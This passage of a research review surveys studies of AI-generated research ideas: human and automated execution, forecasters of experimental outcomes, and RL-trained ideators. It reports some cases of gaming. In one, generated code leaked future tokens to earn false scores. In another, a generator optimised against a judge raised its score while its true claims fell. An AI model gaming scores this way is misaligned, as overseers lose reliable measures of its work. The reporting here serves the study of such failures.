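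The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because an experiment can't make an idea less new. The second group of reviewers counted papers published before December 2024 as existing work, while the first group used a July 2024 cutoff, but the same change applied to the human ideas, which lost only 0.01 points. A poor result may have lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else about an idea, including its novelty. Ideas whose effectiveness scores fell further also tended to fall further on novelty (a correlation of 0.43), although this doesn't show which influenced the other.

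### How well the first score predicted the second

The table shows the correlation within each group between ideas' scores as proposals and their scores as projects, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. If people could tell from a proposal which ideas would succeed, these correlations would tend to be positive.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
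| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting as proposals tended to be among the less exciting ones after they were carried out. But with so few ideas, even this correlation could easily be due to chance. To be significant, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.40, positive or negative, with 24 ideas, and stronger than 0.46 with 19. The study can therefore rule out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one.

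The proposal scores were also very noisy. In the 2024 study, each human idea had about 2.4 reviews on average, and single reviews had a standard deviation of 1.90 for overall quality. If the scores had been unrelated to the idea being reviewed, the ideas' average scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 1.22. The actual figure was 1.16, so the human ideas' averages varied no more than random scores would have. For the AI ideas, the actual figure was 1.34, against 1.14 expected from noise, so those scores carried some information about the ideas.

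Noisy scores are weak predictors of anything, including other noisy scores. The weak correlations therefore show that two or three reviews of a proposal are a poor basis for deciding whether to carry it out. The outcome may still be predictable from the text, since more reviews or a better forecaster might do much better.

### Could the larger fall be an artefact?

Scores that are unusually high by luck tend to be lower the next time, even if nothing has changed. This is called regression to the mean, and it regularly misleads people who compare measurements before and after an event. *Regression to the mean continues to confuse people and lead to errors* (2018), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, gives an example from a letter by Tanya Halliday and colleagues. They objected to a study that called a health programme successful because the participants were taking more steps.

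The AI ideas started with higher scores, so they had more room to fall in this way. But nobody selected them for those scores. The agent and the first author of the 2024 study chose the AI ideas before the reviewers saw them, and the executors received theirs at random. The ideas that people carried out could still have had unusually high scores by chance.

The averages from the full 2024 study give some idea of how much luck could explain. The 49 human ideas averaged 4.69 overall, the AI ideas that the agent ranked highest averaged 4.83, and those that the first author picked averaged 5.32. Replacing the executed ideas' own proposal scores with these averages reduces the difference between the falls in AI and human scores from 1.35 to 0.70 with the agent's selection, or to 1.19 with the first author's. With the agent's selection, luck would account for almost half of the difference, and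 the rest would probably not be statistically significant with only 43 ideas. Regression to the mean is therefore a serious objection to the exact size of the gap in overall scores, but it would have to be very strong to explain the much larger differences in excitement and effectiveness.

The change in reviewers could also have affected the scores, since most of the 58 were new. If the new reviewers were stricter in general, they would have lowered the scores of both kinds of idea. That could explain why the human ideas' overall score fell, but not why the AI ideas fell further. For that, the reviewers would have to be stricter towards AI ideas in particular, which is possible if they could recognise them. Experts could not do so in a small trial for the 2024 study, but by 2025 reviewers may have been more familiar with the kinds of methods and names that models favour, such as Adaptive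 Semantic Masking and Adaptive Contextual Pruning. The human executors wrote their own papers, which would have hidden some of these signs but not the idea itself.

Effort is another possible explanation, since executors spent somewhat fewer hours on the AI ideas. They may have tried less hard if they found the ideas dull or suspected that a model had written them. But the ideas' quality could also explain the shorter hours, because a method that clearly fails leaves less to analyse. The control scores should reveal missing steps or incomplete code, but are less likely to reveal that an executor implemented the plan correctly and stopped refining the prompts early. Such refinement can matter. In the project on forgetting dangerous knowledge, the tuned prompts lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 26.3%, while the original ones left it at 32.0%.

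Finally, the results cover only the executors who finished, and some dropped out. If people gave up on the worst AI ideas, the remaining ones were better than average and the study understates the fall. The study would overstate the fall if people with good AI ideas were more likely to leave, but there is no obvious reason why they would be. The split of 24 to 19 gives no sign of uneven losses, since a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time if every finisher had been equally likely to have either kind of idea.

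### Prompting research and a model from 2024

All the ideas concerned prompting, which made them cheap to carry out. A new prompt can look convincing as a proposal but make no difference when tested. It is unclear whether the ratings of AI ideas would fall as much in fields where theory is a better guide to the outcome. They might fall further for ideas that involve training large models or collecting new data, because more can go wrong in carrying them out. Si and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to such projects or to research outside AI.

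The human ideas were not the researchers' best work. Of the 49 people who wrote one for the 2024 study, 37 came up with it on the spot. On average, the 49 ranked their proposal in about the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on, so it was roughly typical. Their best ideas might have done better.

The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, and their ideas may have too. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with a newer model. In October 2026, Li and Chen described the project as an example of how research ideas evolve and marked its next round as still open.

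The closest recent studies did not have human researchers carry out the ideas. In early 2026, Si and colleagues tested ideas from GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models, but had models carry them out and judged them by benchmark scores. Zhong and colleagues had reviewers rate written proposals from newer models without anyone carrying them out, and the reviewers expected these to succeed less often than the ideas in published papers. If reviewers have become more sceptical of AI proposals, a repeat of the 2025 study could find a smaller gap even if the ideas work no better, because the ideas would get lower scores before being carried out.

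## Predicting which idea will work, checked against known results

Carrying out a new idea is slow, but thousands of older methods already have published results. Researchers can use these results to test a forecaster, meaning a person or model that predicts which of two methods scored higher. The correct answer comes from an experiment, whereas TASTE uses human preference as its label.

### From a results table to a test item

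One pair that Wen and colleagues built compares two methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to answer requests it should refuse. The forecaster sees the goal, a high attack success rate on three benchmarks, and a detailed summary of each method without its results. The label depends only on how many benchmarks each method won, so the first method is the correct answer if it had the higher success rate on two of the three, even if it did much worse on the third.

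Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the goals, methods and scores from conference papers. Researchers usually describe competing methods only briefly, so the summaries of those methods came from the papers that introduced them. Sixteen students then checked the test items. The most common error was mistaking whether a high score was good or bad. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacks but bad in one about defences. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the rate of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. This left 1,585 pairs for testing, with another 6,000 for training.

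### A trained forecaster against experts

The forecasting system combines a search agent with a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on the 6,000 pairs. The search agent improves accuracy less than the training does, and it helps only if it reads whole papers. On a sample of 600 pairs, summaries of full papers raised the accuracy of ordinary GPT-4.1 from 42.0% to 53.0%, while abstracts lowered it to 38.8%.

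| Test set | Pairs | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% | 51.9% for GPT-4.1 without the training |
| Harder NLP pairs | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts |
| Unpublished ideas, each against its baseline | 33 | 63.6% | – |

Other leading models of the time, such as o3, did about as well as untrained GPT-4.1. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but a model gets credit only if it judges a pair correctly twice, with the order of the ideas reversed the second time. Guessing independently each time would score 25%. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it was right on about 65% of the others. The untrained models may therefore have had some skill that their inconsistency hid.

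The human comparison involved 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, and the system was right on 29. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the system beats experts. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact gives 60.0% accuracy.

The 63.6% accuracy on ideas from the 2025 execution study by Si and colleagues is the result closest to the practical use of such a system. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The figure also needs to be compared with the accuracy of always picking the baseline. If the baseline won two thirds of these pairs, that rule would beat the system.

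### A small model trained on leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* draws 11,488 pairs of methods from 724 leaderboards, which are public rankings of methods on a single benchmark. Each label is based on one benchmark, so it is more specific than a label based on the majority result across several. However, the two methods in a pair can come from different papers with different settings.

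Under the same two-order scoring, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 20.1% before training and 77.1% after it. GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%. The trained model was right on 70.9% of the pairs with the closest scores and about 85% of the rest.

The trained model's advantage over GPT-5 disappeared outside NLP. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These pairs were probably harder in general, since they included near ties and GPT-5's score fell by 15 points. But the trained model's score fell by 31 points, so much of what it had learned seems to apply only to NLP benchmarks. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, scored 49.1% on these pairs. That version also scored 67.5% on the test set by Wen and colleagues without further training, so some of its skill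 carries over to pairs that other researchers built.

### Judging whether a plan can test its hypothesis

A forecaster can also help by rejecting experiments that would prove nothing. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *SoundnessBench* whether models can recognise a methodologically sound plan before anyone runs it. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, removed the results, and kept the hypothesis and planned experiments. The labels come from the original reviewers' soundness scores, with middling papers excluded, so they are the opinions of experts who had seen the results.

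Twelve models judged each plan under a standard prompt and under a strict one, which told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong.

| Average over 12 models | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound plans approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound plans approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |

The strict prompt mostly made the models reject more plans, both sound and unsound. The average of their accuracy on sound plans and their accuracy on unsound plans was 58.9% under the standard prompt and 58.2% under the strict one, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate under the standard prompt but rejected every plan under the strict one, while Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate.

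Twelve researchers also judged 327 of the plans without seeing any results. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers labeled unsound, so the reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't explain the models' leniency. The models do detect glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues inserted a severe mismatch between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

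In the natural sciences, experts appear to judge better than models which experimental outcomes they can predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many require a number or a written answer, so the chance level is not 50%. Models answered 14–26% correctly and experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome.

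### Hypotheses that a complete table can check

Published pairs cover only the ideas that somebody chose to test. Yang and Shi avoided this limit by using two benchmarks with complete tables of results. NAS-Bench-201 covers every version of a small neural network component with six connections, each using one of five operations. HPOBench covers 30,000 combinations of settings for a simple network. A model can therefore propose any hypothesis of the right form, and the table shows whether it is true.

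Each hypothesis specifies a change, a condition and a direction. For example, using a 3×3 convolution on connection 2 helps less when connection 0 is switched off. To check a hypothesis, Yang and Shi take the average effect of the change on designs that meet the condition and subtract its average effect on the others. On NAS-Bench-201, the difference must be in the stated direction and at least two percentage points on each of the three image datasets. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 are true, so one chosen at random would be right 11.4% of the time. On HPOBench, 41 of 296 are true.

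A model could score well on truth alone by proposing the obvious. Yang and Shi therefore had other models estimate the probability of every possible claim without seeing the table, and adjusted those estimates to fit how often such claims are true. The score for a set of claims is

R = Σ (*T*ₕ − πₕ),

where *T*ₕ is 1 if claim *h* is true and 0 if it is false, and πₕ is the panel's adjusted probability. A true claim to which the panel gave 40% adds 0.6, while one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1. The convolution claim had a probability of 97%. It has the right direction on all three datasets but misses the two-point threshold on one of them by 0.07 points, so it counts as false and subtracts 0.97.

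The study's main positive result comes from a selection step. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims and then, in a separate call, kept the ten that best fitted a rule written by an automatic optimiser. Under this rule, a claim should be at least 55% likely in Sonnet's own view, and other models should rate it below 50%. Yang and Shi then preregistered new tests, writing down the criteria for success before running them.

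| How Sonnet arrived at ten claims | R per run | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote ten directly | 1.10 | 79% |
| Drafted 30, kept ten at random | 1.32 | – |
| Drafted 30, kept the ten most likely to be true | 0.91 | 82% |
| Drafted 30, kept ten by the rule | 2.87 | 83% |

Selection raised R by 1.77 without lowering the share of true claims. This is evidence that a model can choose better hypotheses without running anything, but the result is narrow. Only 93 of the 240 selected claims were distinct, and removing the ten most influential ones eliminated the gain over the original direct runs. Of the 1.77 points, 0.73 came from avoiding false claims, mostly near misses like the convolution example. Sonnet also may not have followed the rule, because in a separate rating it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had rejected.

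The gain is also measured relative to the panel, and it was not statistically significant against Sonnet's own estimates once the analysis accounted for the repeated claims. Both tables are public, so a generator that has memorized more of them than the panel has could score highly through recall. Yang and Shi tested the step with only one generator on one benchmark. Applying the same rule to claims from GPT-6 Astra helped on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench.

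Small experiments did not reliably improve the hypotheses. After GPT read the results of 100 of them, the share of its claims that were true rose from 89% to 94% on HPOBench but fell from 69% to 50% on NAS-Bench-201. Sonnet's share on NAS-Bench-201 fell from 79% to 45%. Each NAS-Bench-201 experiment changed a single design, and Sonnet often generalised from a quirk of that design.

Preregistration didn't prevent the study from using a bad metric. The panel estimated only how likely an effect was to be higher, and the first version of the score treated the remaining probability as belief that it was lower. That remainder also included the chance of no effect, so a true "lower" claim never counted as surprising. An apparent benefit from experiments for the Claude models passed three preregistered stages before an outside audit found the fault.

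### A guessing game with a known answer

Forecasting and selection both start from existing ideas. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to recognise a good idea from the ability to produce one. A model sees the research problem from a published paper and can ask up to 100 yes-or-no questions to find the solution. A second model reads the paper and answers them. In one game, the problem is to steer a molecule generator toward ring-shaped molecules with little data, and the solution is to guide it with a mathematical description of the molecule's shape. After every ten questions, the first model writes its best guess, and three judges score it from 1 to 10 for closeness to the real solution.

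The game uses 200 papers from ICML 2026. The six models' scores rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points over the first ten questions, but by only 0.2 to 0.8 over the next 20. After that, three models gained almost nothing, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily.

The weaker models scored more than a point higher when they could also choose from other models' questions than when they played alone. In this version, four models each proposed a question in every round and one of them picked which to ask. The scores after 30 rounds were between 5.19 and 5.34, whichever model was picking. The weaker models also found the solution within a few questions when it appeared in a list of possible directions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is generating ideas, not judging them. But the game gives a truthful answer after every question, and a model that can recognise the published solution with such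 help may still be unable to predict whether a new method will work.

### Whether a forecast can replace the experiment

The first concern is contamination, which Wen and colleagues reduce with a cutoff date. The main leaderboard test lacks this protection because its training and test ideas cover the same years and Qwen3-8B's pretraining data may have included the papers. The model's poor score before further training suggests that it couldn't simply recall the results, but the further training could have made stored knowledge easier to use.

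Descriptions can also contain cues to which idea won. New methods usually beat older ones in the papers that introduce them, so a forecaster could often be right by picking whichever idea seems newer. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. They also used a model to suggest other possible cues, such as a more specialised method, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% of pairs where it didn't. Cues may therefore account for some of its accuracy, but probably not most of it. In the leaderboard study, one model trained to explain its answers began to give recency as a reason for preferring an idea, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

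Published pairs also leave out most failures, so new ideas are a better test. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models write 288 ideas for improving or worsening programs on eight small machine learning tasks, and ran every idea. Five models then predicted each program's new score from the idea and the code. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas, and its forecasts explained about half of the variation in results (*R*² = 0.49).

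All five models underestimated large changes, and some confident forecasts were wrong. On a dog-breed identification task, one idea was to restrict an initial classifier ten times more strongly. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. The test may also be easier than real use, because half of the ideas came from a prompt for plausible changes that would make the score worse. A list of only serious attempts at improvement would probably be harder to sort. Bansal and colleagues conclude that forecasts can help decide which ideas to test first but can't replace testing them.

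Forecast accuracy also has a limit that better reasoning cannot remove. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* that a forecast made from a program's text adds no evidence beyond that text. If the text of two programs gives the first a probability η of winning, no forecaster can expect to be right more often than max(η, 1 − η). For example, if all the available information gives one program a 60% chance of winning, expected accuracy on that pair is at most 60% until someone runs the programs.

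Picking the more likely winner can even be the wrong decision. Lee and colleagues give an example in which one program always scores 0.60, while another scores 0.61 with probability 51% and 0 otherwise. The second program wins more often, but the first has nearly twice the expected score.

Several groups have put forecasters inside research agents, where the agents would otherwise run every program they write:

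- Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 18,438 pairs of programs with known results. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time, and a rule that favoured the more complex program managed 50.8%. An agent that used forecasts to decide what to run reached good solutions six times faster than one that ran everything.
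- Lee and colleagues trained a forecaster on 5,000 of those pairs and reached 79.4% on others, or 71.5% when neither program had appeared in training. It made three agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster, with average scores that rose or stayed within 0.01. A forecaster with 56% accuracy lowered the scores of all three.
- Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, raised an agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711 by letting a forecaster choose what to run. Allowing the forecaster to run small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729.

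These agents still run at least the program they submit. Lee and colleagues trained their forecaster on examples from all 26 tasks used to test it, so its accuracy on an unfamiliar task could be much lower.

Another compromise is to run part of an experiment and forecast the rest. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the settings, code and first 20% of each of 682 training runs. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last observed value and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves, against 0.62 for the best curve-fitting program. On noisy reward curves, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. But no method could reliably predict which runs would fail, which is what a researcher most needs to know when deciding whether to stop one.

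Forecasts become less trustworthy when a generator learns to produce ideas that score well on them. Even a forecaster that is right on most ordinary pairs scores some weak ideas highly, and a generator that searches for high scores will tend to find them. Yang and Shi's closest example used a judge of novelty and quality instead of a forecaster. The optimised strategy banned two kinds of claim because experts would find them obvious, but those kinds were the most often true. With GPT-6 Astra on NAS-Bench-201, R still rose by 1.04 while the share of true claims fell from 69% to 26%. The false claims lowered R only a little because the panel had doubted many of them too. Yang and Shi therefore recommend reporting the share of true claims alongside any score for surprise.

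In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) analysed agents trained on predicted scores, treating each prediction as the true score plus a systematic bias and random noise. Their bound on how far the trained agent falls short of the best possible one contains a term that grows with the square of the largest bias and doesn't shrink with more training. To correct the predictions as training continues, they execute about 10% of the groups of solutions and use the real scores. This made training three to four times faster than executing everything, and the resulting agents did at least as well. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which the system runs a few of the ideas its forecaster rates highest and adds the results to the records it uses for later forecasts.

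## Ideas implemented and run automatically

Forecasts can't fully replace experiments, and people can carry out only a few dozen ideas in a study. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, from January 2026, Si and colleagues built a program that can run hundreds of ideas in parallel, and used it to test whether models propose better ideas when they learn from the results.

### From a written idea to a score

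The automated executor takes an idea in ordinary language and returns a benchmark score. One of Claude Opus 4.5's ideas, for example, was to give each attention head in a language model its own learned scaling factor. Attention heads pass information between words, and the scaling would let some heads contribute more than others. An idea like this goes through six steps:

1. The ideator writes the idea and briefly describes the code changes it needs.
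2. A code-writing model reads the idea and the baseline program, and writes ten versions of the change in parallel.
3. The system tries to apply each version to the baseline program. If a version doesn't fit, the model sees the error log and revises it, up to two times.
4. The system keeps the first version that fits.
5. A scheduler works out which GPUs the new program needs and submits the job when they are free.
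6. The GPUs run the experiment. If it finishes, the system records the score and the training logs. If it crashes, the idea gets no valid score.

The repairs in step 3 only make the change fit into the existing code. No step checks that the code does what the idea describes, and the executor doesn't fix programs that crash on the GPUs.

### The two research problems

One research problem concerns pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't trained on. Si and colleagues instead fixed the training time at 25 minutes and scored each idea by 1/loss. They measured the time to reach 3.28 only for the best solution.

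A program can get a falsely good score on this problem by giving the model the words it is supposed to predict. This happened several times during development, when ideas changed the attention mechanism in ways that leaked later words. Si and colleagues therefore made the trained model predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in the final validation, and kept all the evaluation settings fixed.

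The other problem is to improve GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The baseline program uses GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. An idea's score is the highest accuracy the model reaches on the validation problems within a fixed training time. The validation code is in a separate file that the executor can't read or change.

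These measures protect the scoring code, but they don't prevent ideas from scoring well by chance. The GRPO score is already the best of several measurements from one run, and picking the best of hundreds of ideas on the same validation problems increases the role of chance. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also help on other datasets or with larger models.

### The same ideas with another executor

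Before trying to improve ideas, Si and colleagues sampled 50 from each of three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and had each model implement its own ideas. They then had GPT-5 implement ideas from several models. The table gives the completion rates for Sonnet's ideas.

| Problem | Sonnet implements its own ideas | GPT-5 implements the same ideas |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84% | 42% |
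| nanoGPT | 90% | 78% |

On the GRPO problem, 42 of the 50 ideas ran with one executor and 21 with the other. By a rough calculation, this difference is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The nanoGPT difference is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. GPT-5 also completed fewer of its own ideas than the Claude models did of theirs, so it may have been worse at programming in this setup. Alternatively, Sonnet's descriptions of code changes may be easier for Sonnet itself to follow.

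A low score can result from a weak executor rather than a weak idea. If half as many ideas run to completion, best-of-N has half as many results to choose from. Si and colleagues calculated average scores only for ideas that ran, so if an executor fails mostly on difficult ideas, its average mainly reflects the easier ones.

Even a fixed executor, such as TasteVal's coding agent, can favour ideators whose ideas happen to suit it. A fuller test would pair several ideators with several executors and check whether the ideators rank the same with each executor.

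The ideas that failed were mostly those that needed complicated changes or software that the executor couldn't install. One such idea was to train an extra component to predict future rewards. A test item in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) shows how a high overall completion rate can hide such failures. Models read a summary of the study by Si and colleagues and chose between two next steps. Opus 4.5 chose to change the learning method, because a completion rate above 90% suggested that execution already worked. GPT-OSS 120B chose to improve the executor, because complex ideas could not run reliably. The test counts the second answer as the original researchers' choice, although Si and colleagues recommend work on both.

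Agents that run their own experiments can make the same mistake about their own ideas. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, for which it ran 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun focused on optimizers, the algorithms that update a network during training. Weaker models often took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique, row normalization, because of scaling bugs in its own code.

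### Search guided by results

Even without learning from results, the best of 50 ideas beat the baseline. Sonnet's best GRPO idea reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the baseline, and Opus's best nanoGPT idea lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.237. Si and colleagues then used an evolutionary search, which builds new ideas from the results of earlier ones:

1. The ideator writes a batch of ideas, 50 for GRPO or 80 for nanoGPT, and the executor runs them.
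2. For half of the next batch, the ideator sees earlier ideas that beat the baseline and writes variants that combine their strengths. This is exploitation.
3. For the other half, it sees a random sample of all earlier ideas, as many as fit in the prompt, and must propose something completely different. This is exploration.
4. The executor runs the new batch and adds the results to the record.
5. The process repeats, with a growing share of exploitation, until the search has produced 500 GRPO ideas or 800 nanoGPT ideas.

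The ideator itself doesn't change during the search and learns only from the examples in its prompt.

To see whether this feedback helps, Si and colleagues compared the search with best-of-N, using GPT-5 on the nanoGPT problem. The two methods performed about equally after 80 ideas, but the search was clearly ahead after 160 and 240. Both methods ran the same number of ideas, so the advantage came from using the earlier results. The comparison covers only one model, one problem and the first three batches. Over the full search, Opus kept finding better ideas, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

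| | GRPO: accuracy | nanoGPT: time to reach a loss of 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% (Sonnet) | 19.7 minutes (Opus) |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human GRPO result comes from a graduate course at Stanford University, where students competed on the same problem with the same training time. The search's lead of 0.6 points is too small to show that it beat the best student, because each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.65 points even with 5,000 validation problems. The improvement of 21.4 points over the baseline is far too large to be sampling error.

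The nanoGPT result is much further from the human record. The search made training 1.8 times faster, while the contestants had made it 17 times faster by December 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the search optimised the loss after 25 minutes, while the contestants optimised the time to reach a loss of 3.28. But that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Parameter tuning and new algorithms

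Sonnet got its best GRPO result by simplifying the baseline. GRPO normally limits how far each update can move the model, and corrects for the answers having been written by a slightly older version of the model. Sonnet removed both features, which made training work better here, and then tuned the settings of the simpler method. It reached 69.4% in an early round, and no later round scored higher.

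Si and colleagues had a model sort all the ideas into two kinds. Hyperparameter ideas only change existing settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. Algorithmic ideas need new code.

| Ideator and problem | Share of hyperparameter ideas | Best hyperparameter idea | Best algorithmic idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GRPO | 5.0% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Sonnet, GRPO | 41.1% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
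| Opus, GRPO | 3.7% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5, nanoGPT | 15.4% | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Sonnet, nanoGPT | 31.3% | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Opus, nanoGPT | 8.7% | 3.147 | 3.141 |

The best idea was usually algorithmic, but algorithmic ideas did badly on average. On nanoGPT, their average loss was between 3.42 and 3.89, depending on the model, much worse than the baseline's 3.255. Hyperparameter ideas averaged between 3.25 and 3.33.

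The two kinds are also hard to separate. Opus's winning nanoGPT idea widens part of the network, adds shortcuts between layers and averages the model's weights over training. It also changes the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.00168 and shortens the warm-up from 256 steps to 173. Together, these changes lowered the loss by 0.114, but the score doesn't show which of them mattered. Single changes that Si and colleagues picked out as examples had much smaller effects. The scaling factors for attention heads lowered the loss by 0.016, and most of the others lowered it by less than 0.006.

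A program can also score well even if its new component does nothing. In one late round, Sonnet proposed a "mathematical working memory" for the GRPO problem. The program collects formulas from correct answers and adds them to later prompts. It reached 58.0%, ten points above the baseline. But it also raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.000025, and the search had already reached 69.4% without any such memory, so the score doesn't show that the memory helped.

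Si and colleagues did not assess novelty, which they considered beyond the scope of their study. They did report that several ideas closely resembled papers from the preceding three months, although the models could not search the literature. One idea was to reward a model for giving answers that differ from one another. Another was to blend each word's representation with those of the two or three words before it.

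Both ideas would have looked poor judging by the executor's results. A version of the diversity reward scored only 19.2%, and the blending idea never ran successfully. The published methods may depend on details that the models left out, or may not suit these small problems. The implementations could also have been faulty, and the scores don't show which explanation is correct.

The Prime Intellect runs give a more direct, though informal, assessment of novelty. The models had no internet access, and almost all of them found the same winning ideas, which resembled methods already in the literature. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. The better models differed from the others mainly in testing their ideas more carefully, for instance by repeating borderline experiments and returning to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the program.

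### Why reinforcement learning improved only the average

Si and colleagues also trained the ideator itself. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, with each idea's execution score as the reward. In each round, the model wrote 256 ideas for the GRPO problem or 128 for nanoGPT, and the executor tried to run them all. Ideas that failed to run scored 0. Running all the ideas from one nanoGPT round at once took 1,024 GPUs.

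The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the GRPO problem after 40 rounds, and from 0.194 to 0.246 on nanoGPT after 68. The best reward in each round went up and down without a clear trend.

Fewer failures could explain the whole increase in the averages, even if no idea beat the baseline. On the GRPO problem, an idea that runs and matches the baseline scores 0.480. Actual scores varied, but if every successful run had scored 0.480, the averages would imply that the share of ideas that ran rose from 53% to 71%. On nanoGPT, matching the baseline gives a reward of 1/3.255, or 0.307, and the same calculation gives a rise from 63% to 80%.

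Other evidence suggests that the model learned to avoid ideas that might fail. The model reasons in writing before it proposes an idea. In the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed long reasoning ran less often than those that followed short reasoning. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which are harder to implement. The reasoning became much shorter during training.

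The ideas also became less varied. Two simple nanoGPT changes, replacing one standard normalization method with another and averaging the model's weights over time, made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 by the end.

This is a natural result of rewarding the average score. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50, while a risky idea scores 70 one time in ten and otherwise scores 0. Risky ideas then average 7, so training favours the safe one. But a researcher looking for a breakthrough needs only one good idea, and in a batch of 100 risky ideas, at least one would almost certainly score 70.

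Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the GRPO problem: showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer output, and penalising ideas that shared many words with those from the previous round. None clearly helped in early rounds, so they stopped these runs.

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, offer a possible explanation for why the word penalty failed. They trained an ideator on the history of code changes in a software project, with rewards from a model that predicts whether a change will help. Training changed measures of variety in wording by 2–8% and measures of variety in methods by 18–29%. The ideator kept rewording the same few kinds of idea, which a penalty on repeated words would not catch.

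A more accurate predictor narrowed the range of ideas further. As its accuracy in picking the better of two ideas rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the share of ideas from the most common family of methods rose from 49.1% to 58.8% and then 62.5%. Errors in the reward therefore don't fully explain the narrowing.

Zou and colleagues correct for it by lowering the rewards of families that usually score well. The new reward for idea *i* is

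*R*ᵢ − β · *s* · φ(*c*ᵢ),

where *R*ᵢ is the original reward, *s* is the spread of rewards in the current group of ideas, and φ(*c*ᵢ) measures how far the idea's family usually scores above or below the average family. The constant β sets the strength of the correction. The best idea from each family keeps its original reward, so a strong idea doesn't suffer for belonging to a popular family.

They tested the ideas on a commercial recommender system at Alibaba, using a coding agent to carry them out. The table shows how often at least one of an ideator's top ideas reduced the system's loss.

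| Ideator | Top idea only | Top three ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 46% |
| Trained model without the correction | 68% | 79% |
| Trained model with the correction | 69% | 83% |

The trained model had most of its advantage even without the correction, so the advantage probably comes from learning what had worked in similar code. Any reduction in loss, however small, counts as a success, so the table doesn't show that the trained model had the best single idea. The correction helps mainly when several ideas are run, which would be expected if it makes the ideas more varied.

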